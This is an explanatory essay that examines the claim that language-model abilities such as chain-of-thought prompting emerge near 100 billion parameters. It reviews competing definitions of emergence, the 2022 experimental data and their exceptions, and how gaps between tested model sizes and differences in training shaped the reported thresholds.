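# Do capabilities emerge near 100 billion parameters? How to test a reported threshold

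## What an emergent capability is and why a size threshold was claimed

An emergent capability is one that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. Wei, Tay and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" this way in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and collected dozens of reported cases. Several of the best-known capabilities, most notably reasoning step by step when prompted to, first appeared in models of around 100 billion parameters. Critics replied that such jumps may come from how researchers score and compare models. The dispute is still open, and a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found no consensus even on what the term means.

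### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol that the model handles as one unit. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes them gradually, over a huge body of text, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

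OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient example because much of the evidence on emergence involves it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and used the name GPT-3 only for the largest. A model family is a set of models like this, from one developer and meant to share architecture and data. Each model in this family trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words at the paper's average of 0.7 words per token.

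Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. When the network reads a token, each parameter requires two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. With GPT-3's exact count of 174.6 billion parameters, the rule gives 6 × (174.6 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure that Brown and colleagues list. Their count leaves out attention, the operation by which the network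 relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

The rule is still standard. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to dense models of the Qwen3 family, and *UberWeb* (2026) applies it to many recent open models. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for these models one counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token.

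"Scale" can therefore mean parameters or compute. The choice hardly matters within the GPT-3 family, because all eight models were trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises with size. The same was roughly true of most dense families before 2022, which is why Wei and colleagues could treat "10^23 FLOP" and "about 100 billion parameters" as one threshold.

Parameter count and training compute no longer rise together as closely as they did. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data, suggests that GPT-3 was trained on far too little text. By one of the study's methods, a model of 175 billion parameters should train on about 4.3 trillion tokens, fourteen times as many as GPT-3 did, and another method gives 12 trillion. Developers now train small models for much longer still. Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters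 and 36 trillion training tokens, took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *UberWeb*. That is more compute than GPT-3 took, for a model with about a hundredth of the parameters. A threshold measured in one model family in 2022 may therefore have been a threshold in parameters, in compute or in something correlated with both, and the original curves are not enough to tell which.

### Why loss falls smoothly while a task score may jump

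The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss. For a single token, it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over many tokens, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means the model gave the correct token a probability of 10%, and a loss of 0.69 means 50%.

Loss falls predictably with scale. Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for their eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and found that it followed a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a fixed factor cuts the loss by a fixed proportion. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The line continued for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond earlier work, with only small deviations, so a developer can estimate a large model's loss fairly well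 before training it.

The model's abilities are harder to predict. Researchers often test a particular task with few-shot prompting. They put some solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 work) before a new problem and let the model continue the text, without changing any parameters. For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 random problems per task and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used the three-digit addition results as its leading example of a jump. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, the 13-billion model 8%, and the 175-billion model 80%.

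Such scores have to be compared with the chance level, the score that random guessing would give. Chance is practically zero for three-digit addition and 25% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects with four options per question. In DeepMind's Gopher model family, every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%.

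Most tasks improve more smoothly than this. Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement on most of their tasks, including trivia questions, where scores climbed steadily with size. The cases that need explaining are those where the scaling curve, a plot of score against scale, stays flat near chance and then rises.

Loss can fall smoothly while a task score jumps because the loss is an average over every token in the text. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens drops by 4.5, but the overall average drops by only 0.0000045, which is too small to see on the loss curve.

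A capability can also improve for some time before the score moves. Wei and colleagues examined six tasks on which scores had jumped, all from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss was already falling among small models whose scores were close to chance, which means that these models were giving the correct answers more and more probability, but not yet enough to raise the scores. The critics based their argument about scoring rules on this kind of gap between loss and score. Wei and colleagues drew the more limited conclusion that models can improve without a visible change in score, but that the falling loss does not explain why the score eventually rises sharply or predict the model size at which it will.

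### Three definitions of emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it, and that on a scaling curve, performance stays near chance up to a critical threshold and then rises well above chance. Applying this definition requires a known chance level and test results from models on both sides of the supposed threshold.

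Wei and colleagues extend the idea to prompting and training techniques, which count as emergent if they bring no benefit until the model is large enough. The most famous number comes from chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing a model worked examples with intermediate steps so that it writes out steps before its own answer. On their scaling curve for Google's LaMDA family, this beat ordinary prompting only at about 10^23 FLOP, or around 100 billion parameters. They write that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property", since better data might lower it, and they expressly do not claim that any specific scale is required. Much of the later talk of a 100-billion-parameter threshold is stronger than what they wrote.

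Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, define emergence as sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, on specific tasks, as scale increases. The size at which the change comes must be one that nobody could have foreseen. This test is stricter than requiring only that one model fails and a bigger one succeeds, which any steady improvement from nothing to something would pass. Schaeffer and colleagues deny that abilities emerge in this stricter sense, but they do not deny that GPT-3 adds better than the smaller models in its family.

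The third definition comes from the study of complex systems, where "emergence" has an older and more technical meaning. An engineer can predict how a liquid will flow from a few large-scale quantities, such as its total mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of each molecule. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues for the same standard for language models. An ability should count as emergent only if researchers can identify "coarse-grained" variables inside the network, a small set of quantities that explains and predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters.

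On this view, a capability can emerge without appearing abruptly. Krakauer and colleagues list a sudden transition among the typical signs of emergence, along with reorganisation as the system grows, compressed internal representations, new internal building blocks for encoding regularities, and transfer from one task to another. Only some of these need to hold. A sudden jump is also not enough to show emergence. Their counterexample is a computer program that works only once someone has written its last control loop. Finishing the program takes its performance from nothing to full success, but nothing has emerged. Since training builds structure from human text into every part of a language model, they think outward behaviour alone can never establish emergence in one.

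A closer candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Wei's definition does not apply, because no increase in scale was involved. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious about this case, because a later study described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because there was only weak evidence that the network used the model to choose moves.

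Very few abilities have evidence of this kind. Berti and colleagues, who adopt the mechanism standard, note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not yet been tested against it.

### How one curve gets three verdicts

Imagine a model family in six sizes, tested on multiple-choice questions with four options, so that chance is 25%.

| Parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion | 30 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion |
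|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25% | 26% | 31% | 39% | 47% | 55% |

The capability is emergent by Wei's definition but not by Schaeffer's. It meets Wei's because the two smallest models score at chance, so anyone who had seen only those two would have predicted no improvement, yet the largest scores more than twice the chance level. It doesn't meet Schaeffer's because each step up in size from 10 billion parameters on adds eight points, so someone who had seen the models up to 100 billion could have predicted the largest model's score exactly.

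The table can't be used to tell whether the capability is emergent by Krakauer's definition. Researchers would have to look inside the 300-billion-parameter model. If they found a compact mechanism that predicted its answers, and interfering with that mechanism changed the answers accordingly, the capability would be emergent despite the gentle curve. If they found a great many memorised shortcuts, it would not be emergent, even if accuracy had leapt suddenly from 26% to 55%.

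A reported threshold is the size of the smallest tested model that showed the capability, so it depends on which sizes were tested and what score counts as showing it. In the table, the threshold is 10 billion parameters if 31% counts as better than guessing, and 30 billion if a clearer margin is required. A model with 5 billion parameters might have shown the capability too, but nobody trained one.

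The claim about 100 billion parameters is about emergence in Wei's sense, but most of the argument over it concerns the sharpness and unpredictability in Schaeffer's. A reader can accept that chain-of-thought prompting failed in the small models of 2022 and worked in the large ones, and still doubt that the change was sudden.

### Why it matters, and what to check

Developers cannot prepare for a capability that appears without warning, which Ganguli and colleagues raise as a problem for safety assurance. Their examples, such as addition, are harmless, but a harmful capability could also be missing from small models and appear in a large one. Tests on small models give some warning if the capability grows gradually, but if it is really absent below a threshold, no test can detect it until the large model exists. A false threshold is also a problem, because it gives people a reason not to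 test the models below it.

To find out whether a reported threshold holds, one can run these checks in order:

1. State the claim in full, with the capability, the model family, the prompt, the scoring rule and the size.
2. List the model sizes that the researchers compared, and find out what else differed between those models.
3. Score the same outputs with a rule that gives partial credit, and see whether the jump is still there.
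4. Count the test questions, because a short test cannot tell a weak capability from none.
5. Repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and see whether the threshold stays where it was.
6. Look for newer models below the threshold that have the capability.
7. Decide whether what is left of the threshold can support predictions about new models, or only describes the old ones.

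## State the claim: what was reported near 100 billion parameters

Nobody could check the claim "chain-of-thought prompting emerges at 100 billion parameters" as it stands, because it doesn't specify which problems the models had to solve, who trained them, what text came before each question, how the researchers marked the answers, or how large the largest failing model was. Someone who got good results from a 50-billion-parameter model could not tell whether they had refuted the claim or tested a different one.

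A checkable version names the task, the model family, the prompt, the scoring rule, the last size that failed and the first size that succeeded. For one of the experiments behind the 100-billion figure, it would read:

Google's LaMDA models with up to 8 billion parameters got fewer final answers right on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, when the eight worked examples in the prompt included the steps than when they gave only the answers. The LaMDA model with 68 billion parameters got more right when the examples included the steps.

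This version would be false if the 8-billion-parameter model gained from the written steps, or if the 68-billion-parameter model did not. Under this version, the threshold at which the steps change from harming to helping is above 8 billion parameters and no higher than 68 billion, a range that does not include 100 billion.

"Failed" here means that the model does no better with a prompting technique than without it, so a technique can succeed on a model that still gets most questions wrong. For example, LaMDA 68B solved 5.7% of the GSM8K problems with ordinary prompting and 8.2% with chain-of-thought prompting.

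### Twenty-two thresholds from 2022

The 100-billion figure goes back to two papers with the same first author, Jason Wei of Google. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested step-by-step prompting. Wei, Tay and colleagues then included its result with many others in their survey of emergent abilities. The survey's main table lists the smallest model that showed each ability. One row covers "many" BIG-Bench tasks at many sizes, and the other 22 each give a single size.

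| Smallest model that succeeded | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 1 | Adding eight-digit numbers, after training on written-out working (LaMDA) |
| 6 to 13 billion | 5 | Three-digit addition and subtraction (GPT-3); spotting toxic comments (Gopher) |
| 52 to 70 billion | 7 | Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems (LaMDA); instruction tuning (FLAN) |
| 175 billion | 5 | Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction (GPT-3); average score on MMLU (GPT-3) |
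| 280 billion | 3 | Answering questions truthfully (Gopher) |
| 540 billion | 1 | Telling word meanings apart in context (PaLM) |

Fifteen of the 22 entries lie between 52 and 280 billion parameters, six lie below and one above. The fifteen form a real cluster whose range includes 100 billion, but no entry lies between 70 and 175 billion, partly because developers had trained few models of those sizes. The cluster is slightly tighter in training compute, running from 1.3 × 10^23 to 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher rose above chance on MMLU only in their largest versions, which have 70 and 280 billion parameters but took about the same compute to train.

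The reported threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. On BIG-Bench's arithmetic test, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's performance jumped at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion, more than five times as many. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can distinguish between meanings of a word, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance when given one example. PaLM, a later Google family, beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The survey also lists 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance.

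How researchers got a model to write out its working mattered even more. For the 40-million entry, they trained LaMDA models further on the intermediate results of sums, a method known as a scratchpad. The 68-billion entry is for chain-of-thought prompting, which also makes a model write intermediate steps but involves no further training. The tasks differ too, so comparing the two numbers doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The same table supports both "writing out steps helps from 68 billion parameters" and "writing out steps helps from 40 million", which contradict each other unless the method and task are specified.

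Wei, Tay and colleagues give two model sizes for chain-of-thought prompting. Their table lists LaMDA at 68 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while their text gives "~100B parameters" and 10^23 FLOP. The compute figure is rounded fairly, but the parameter figure overstates the model's size by almost half. They also say they are not claiming that a specific scale is required, and that emergence is probably best viewed as a function of many correlated variables.

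A longer catalogue spreads the thresholds out further. Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a post on his own website, sorted 67 emergent BIG-Bench tasks by the model that first managed them:

| Model | Tasks |
|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 3 |
| GPT-3 13B | 2 |
| PaLM 62B (64B in the post) | 14 |
| LaMDA 137B | 8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15 |
| PaLM 540B | 25 |

The 540-billion model has the largest group. Another 37 tasks fall between 62 and 175 billion, and five at 13 billion or below. The sorting method limits what can be concluded from these counts. Two of the survey's authors decided by hand which tasks had scored "near-random" in small models, which they acknowledge is potentially subjective. They also left a task out of the PaLM groups if it had already emerged in GPT-3 or LaMDA, even if a smaller PaLM model could do it, so an entry of "GPT-3 175B" does not mean that every smaller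 model of 2022 failed.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is also listed at 68 billion parameters in the table and about 100 billion in the text. The technique further trains a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can carry out a new task from a description alone. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers applied it to a 137-billion-parameter model, using more than 60 datasets, and called the result FLAN.

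The researchers tested FLAN on types of task that it had not seen during instruction tuning. They grouped the datasets by type, held back one group, trained on the others, and then gave the model the held-back tasks without any worked examples. For instance, when they tested whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another, its instruction tuning had included no tasks of that type. FLAN did substantially better than the same model before instruction tuning.

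The threshold comes from repeating the procedure on models of several sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues report that instruction tuning lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them only at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Specifically, the claim is that training on these instruction datasets made a LaMDA model with 8 billion parameters worse at unseen types of task and one with 68 billion better.

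The survey contains the first exceptions. Another group soon produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model, which uses one part of the network to read the input and another to write the output. LaMDA is a decoder-only model, a single network that continues a text. OpenAI's InstructGPT work added training on human feedback, after which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones. In a later passage, Wei, Tay and colleagues restrict their statement to decoder-only models with at least 68 billion parameters. The shorter claim that "instruction following emerges at 100B" leaves out this restriction.

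### The chain-of-thought experiment

Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and put the same eight before each question in four of their five maths tests. For the fifth, AQuA, which is multiple choice, they took four examples from the test's training set. The chain-of-thought version included a few sentences of working before each example's answer, and the standard version left them out. The researchers counted a response as correct if its final answer was correct.

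They ran the comparison on five collections of models:

- LaMDA at 422 million, 2, 8, 68 and 137 billion parameters.
- PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion.
- UL2, a Google model with 20 billion.
- Four GPT models from OpenAI's paid service, for which they give sizes of 350 million, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion.
- Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, for which they give no size.

Wei, Wang and colleagues write only that the service's model names "presumably" correspond to the GPT sizes, so the claim about the GPT models relies on inferred parameter counts.

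The pattern is clearest on GSM8K, the hardest of the maths tests for standard prompting. Scores are percentages of problems solved. The smaller LaMDA and GPT models, which are omitted here, also did worse with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Standard | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
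| GPT 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |

In each of the three families, the technique lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the large ones. The change came between 8 and 68 billion parameters for LaMDA, between 6.7 and 175 billion for GPT, and between 8 and 62 billion for PaLM. The experiment doesn't require a common threshold, but if there was one, it was between 8 and 62 billion, which is below 100 billion. UL2 is the only model of known size inside that range, and its gain of 0.3 points is too small to narrow the range.

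The threshold also depends on how much improvement counts as success. If any gain counts, LaMDA passes at 68 billion parameters. If the technique has to double the score, as it did for the largest GPT and PaLM models, LaMDA passes only at 137 billion. If the model has to solve half the problems, only PaLM 540B and Codex, which scored 63.1%, pass.

Several control experiments tested what produced the gain. To check whether extra output helps simply by giving a model more computation before it answers, the researchers had LaMDA 137B write a row of dots in place of the working. It solved 6.4% of the GSM8K problems, about the same as with standard prompting. It solved 6.1% when it put the working after the answer, and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. The gain came only when the model wrote its reasoning in words before the answer, so "reasoning" is too broad a name for the capability in the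 claim.

The claim should also include the exact prompt, because a model can seem to lack an ability under one prompt and show it under another. LaMDA 137B solved between 11.1% and 17.6% of the GSM8K problems when other members of the team wrote the reasoning steps for the same eight example questions, when one of them wrote the steps more tersely, or when the examples came from GSM8K itself, compared with 6.5% under standard prompting. On a simple task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the score varied much more, from 71.4% to 99.6%, depending on who wrote the steps. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, but the model solved the task perfectly with a prompt written by a third.

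Nearly all of these comparisons of wording used LaMDA 137B, a model on which the technique already worked. They show that its success there did not depend on one person's style, but not whether different examples would have made the technique work on an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Small models that gained and large models that lost

Wei, Wang and colleagues write in their main text that chain-of-thought prompting "only yields performance gains when used with models of ∼100B parameters". Their appendix contains many exceptions, both gains in smaller models and a lack of gains in models that large.

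| Task | Model | Standard | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | PaLM 8B | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| CSQA (commonsense questions) | UL2 20B | 34.2 | 51.4 |
| SayCan (choosing a robot's actions) | UL2 20B | 20.0 | 41.7 |
| MultiArith (maths problems with several steps) | PaLM 8B | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | PaLM 62B | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | LaMDA 137B | 25.5 | 20.6 |
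| CSQA | GPT 175B | 79.5 | 73.5 |

PaLM 8B's gain on sports sentences is as large, in points, as PaLM 62B's gain on GSM8K. Each sports sentence is either plausible or not, so guessing would score 50%, and PaLM 8B went from barely better than that to right three times in four. On MultiArith, PaLM 8B nearly quadrupled its score, while LaMDA 8B fell from 5.2% to 2.4%. The two models have about the same number of parameters, so size alone cannot explain why the technique helped one and harmed the other.

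The experiment included seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Across the five main maths tests, chain-of-thought prompting lowered their scores in 30 of 35 comparisons. Four of the five gains came from PaLM 8B, which improved on every test except GSM8K. In 2022, then, PaLM 8B was the one clear exception to the rule that small models do not benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems.

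It hardly held on the five commonsense tests. The same seven models gained in 15 of 35 comparisons, lost in 18 and tied in two. Some of these gains mean little. For example, the GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 12.0% to 19.2% on CSQA, where guessing among five options would give 20%. Scores as far below chance as 12.0% usually mean that the model gave no readable answer. This doesn't explain PaLM 8B's 75.2% on the sports task.

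The smaller models failed partly because they made arithmetic mistakes. Wei, Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which a computer program redid the calculations in the model's written working. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easy word problems, this raised the score of the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 from 19.1% to 42.7%, compared with 16.6% under standard prompting. UL2 had often set the problem up correctly and then miscalculated. On the harder problems in GSM8K, the program raised its score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so there the model also lacked something other than arithmetic.

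The researchers also read 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B. In 20 the model had misunderstood the question, in 18 it had left out a step, and 7 had other faults, such as repetition. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial portion of each group. The researchers concluded that success probably depends on several abilities, including arithmetic, understanding the question and staying on topic. If so, there is little reason to expect one threshold for all tasks, because tasks need these abilities in different proportions.

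### What "~100B" summarises

The figure makes sense as an order of magnitude. Because model sizes vary so widely, researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, where sizes from about 32 to 316 billion are closer to 100 billion than to 10 billion or 1 trillion. That range includes all fifteen entries in the cluster, which run from 52 to 280 billion, and the smallest model in each family that gained on GSM8K, at 62, 68 and 175 billion. The models that lost on GSM8K had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is closer to 10 billion than to 100 billion. For the maths results, it is reasonable to say that models of around 10 billion parameters mostly failed and models of around 100 billion mostly succeeded.

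The 100 billion figure stops being reasonable when it is treated as a boundary. Wei, Wang and colleagues come close to doing this in their section on symbol puzzles, where they write that the ability "only arises at the scale of 100B model parameters". One puzzle was to join the last letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 62B solved more than 85% of these, and LaMDA 68B solved more than half. Anyone who treated 100 billion as a strict boundary would have predicted that both models would fail.

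The same puzzle shows how much the threshold depends on the difficulty of the task, even when the rule for solving it stays the same. Wei, Wang and colleagues kept the two-name examples in the prompt but asked for three names, then four. PaLM 62B dropped to 59.6% with three names and 13.4% with four, while PaLM 540B solved 94.8% and 63.0%. PaLM 8B solved almost none of either.

The claim about 100 billion parameters spread much more widely, but the paper's appendix includes a more cautious one, that chain of thought "actually hurts performance for most models smaller than 10B parameters". This claim fits the maths results well and describes what happened at sizes the researchers had tested.

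### How the figure became a fixed threshold

In May 2022, Google Research's blog post *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* gave the result without the exceptions, stating that the benefits "only materialize" with enough parameters, "around 100B". Six months later, Google's post on the survey, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), included the caveat that the scale of emergence can differ between tasks and models. Later authors mostly repeated the number and left out the caveat.

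The reported threshold soon shifted from "around" to "over" 100 billion parameters. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote that reasoning ability "may emerge" at a certain scale, "such as models with over 100 billion parameters". Their wording is hedged, but it places the successful models at 62 and 68 billion parameters below the threshold and extends a finding about one prompting technique to reasoning in general. Because they treated reasoning as rare in small models, they focused their survey on techniques for large ones.

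Kendiukhov's 2025 review, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, drops the hedge as well. It gives "chain-of-thought reasoning emerging at 100B parameters" as an example of a sharp transition. It credits Wei and colleagues with documenting more than 100 abilities "with specific scale thresholds" but omits their caveat that no particular scale is required. The review states the 100B figure without qualification, even though it elsewhere discusses both the criticism of scoring rules and the view that a model's loss predicts its abilities better than its size does.

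Works published in 2026 still repeated the figure, usually as background to other subjects. *LLM2IR* (2026), a paper on text retrieval, describes chain-of-thought reasoning as reliable only in large models, "e.g., over 100B parameters". This was already wrong for the models of 2022, since PaLM 62B tripled its GSM8K score with the technique. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the size at "typically" 100 billion or more, but distinguishes models that reason in steps because the prompt contains examples from models that learned to do so through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. The 2022 threshold concerned only prompting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions "a certain threshold" without giving a size, then presents the argument that the jumps come from the scoring rule.

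Two papers reject the figure. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) puts a jump in chain-of-thought results on CSQA at around 1.6 billion parameters in much newer models. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) argues from older models that scale is not the deciding factor. It cites OPT (175 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion), which are open models that fail at chain of thought, and UL2 (20 billion) and Codex (12 billion), which benefit from it. If this is right, 100 billion parameters are neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to benefit from chain of thought.

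The UL2 example is solid, because the model gained on all five maths tests in the 2022 experiment, though never by more than about three points. The Codex example is weaker, because Wei, Wang and colleagues did not know the size of the version they tested. For OPT and BLOOM, the survey counts a model as failing if chain of thought does worse than direct prompting "or fine-tuning on smaller models". A large model could gain a good deal from chain of thought and still lose to a small one fine-tuned for the task, so even this rebuttal can't be checked until the comparison is specified.

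## Check which model sizes were compared and what else differed

The two largest GPT-3 models have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If a capability is missing from the smaller one and present in the larger one, it could have started at any size above 13 billion, up to 175 billion. A reported threshold of 175 billion is therefore only the upper end of a thirteenfold range, whose lower end is the largest size that failed.

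### Gaps between the tested sizes

Wei, Tay and colleagues list the size of every model highlighted in their survey, and the table below shows the larger ones from each family. The last three columns are hypothetical and give the threshold researchers would have reported for each family if a capability had really started at 15, 50 or 100 billion parameters in all of them. All sizes are in billions of parameters.

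| Family | Larger sizes | Widest step | If it started at 15 | If at 50 | If at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13, 175 | 13× | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Gopher | 7.1, 280 | 39× | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| Chinchilla | 7.1, 70 | 10× | 70 | 70 | none |
| PaLM | 8, 62, 540 | 9× | 62 | 62 | 540 |
| Anthropic's models | 12, 52 | 4× | 52 | 52 | none |
| LaMDA | 8.6, 29, 69, 137 | 3× | 29 | 69 | 137 |

In five of the six families, the reported threshold would have been the same whether the capability started at 15 or at 50 billion parameters. These reported thresholds range from 52 to 280 billion, the same range as the cluster in the survey. Agreement between families on "about 100 billion" is weak evidence for a threshold there, because most developers' next model after about 10 billion parameters had 50 billion or more. A true threshold of 100 billion fits the survey less well than a lower one,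 because the survey credits Chinchilla 70B, PaLM 62B and Anthropic's 52-billion model with at least one capability each, and all three would have failed.

For MMLU, the 57-subject multiple-choice test, the survey gives thresholds of 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. The largest models that failed had 13, 7.1 and 7.1 billion parameters, respectively, so the three intervals overlap between 13 and 70 billion. A single threshold anywhere in that range would account for all three results.

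Only the LaMDA family could have distinguished a threshold at 15 billion parameters from one at 50 billion, because it includes a 29-billion-parameter model. Wei, Wang and colleagues skipped that model in their chain-of-thought experiment, going from 8 billion straight to 68 billion (8.6 and 69 billion in the survey's more exact list). Testing it would have narrowed the interval to between 29 and 69 billion if the model failed, or to between 8.6 and 29 billion if it succeeded, which is well below the reported "about 100 billion".

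When the largest model in a family fails, the interval has no upper end, and one can conclude only that the family's threshold, if it has one, is higher. GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, the test of word meanings, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be GPT-3's design, since it processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM, which also processes text from left to right, beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters.

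### What else grew with the model

Larger models were often also trained on more text. The next table, calculated from the survey's list, shows the factors by which parameters, training tokens and compute increased across the steps in model size that matter most for the 100-billion claim.

| Step | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B to 175B | 13.5× | 1.0× | 13.6× |
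| PaLM 8B to 62B | 7.8× | 1.0× | 7.8× |
| Gopher 7.1B to 280B | 39× | 1.1× | 43× |
| Chinchilla 7.1B to 70B | 9.9× | 6.7× | 66× |
| LaMDA 8.6B to 29B | 3.4× | 1.0× | 3.4× |
| LaMDA 8.6B to 69B | 8.0× | 2.2× | 18× |
| LaMDA 8.6B to 137B | 16× | 5.1× | 82× |

LaMDA 137B had 16 times as many parameters as LaMDA 8.6B, but it was also trained on five times as much text and used about 80 times as much compute. If it can do something that the smaller model can't, any of these differences could be the reason. The untested 29-billion model was trained on the same number of tokens as the 8.6-billion model, 132 billion, so comparing those two would have held the amount of data constant.

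Within each of the GPT-3 and PaLM families, all models were trained on the same amount of text. This rules out the amount of text as an explanation for differences within a family, but compute then rises in step with parameters, so comparing a family's fully trained models can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them requires models from different families, or from the same family at different stages of training.

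Recalculating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens can reveal mistakes in published tables. The survey's model list gives 2.65 × 10^22 FLOP for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, less than half the figure for the 12-billion-parameter model beside it. The formula gives 2.65 × 10^23, which agrees with the survey's table of thresholds.

The difference in token counts may also help explain why written steps helped PaLM 8B on MultiArith but hurt LaMDA 8B, a model of about the same size. PaLM 8B was trained on 780 billion tokens and LaMDA 8B on 132 billion, so training PaLM 8B took 5.5 times as much compute, and more than training LaMDA 29B. This doesn't prove that the extra training made the difference, because the models also learned from different text.

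Compute cannot be the whole explanation either. PaLM 62B beat chance on the 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, yet it was trained with less compute (2.9 × 10^23 FLOP) than GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23) or LaMDA (5.5 × 10^23). Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better data, including more program code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody had tested these differences one at a time, because, they say, it would have cost too much. The survey *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) also notes that PaLM 62B outperformed LaMDA 137B at reasoning and gives a higher-quality corpus as a possible reason. On questions in Persian, a model seems to have needed both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters.

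### The 175-billion model in the chain-of-thought experiment

The GPT models in the chain-of-thought experiment differed in training data as well as size. Wei, Wang and colleagues used text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 for the three smaller sizes and text-davinci-002 for 175 billion parameters. According to an OpenAI help article on what its models know of current events, the training data ends in October 2019 for the three smaller models and in June 2021 for text-davinci-002.

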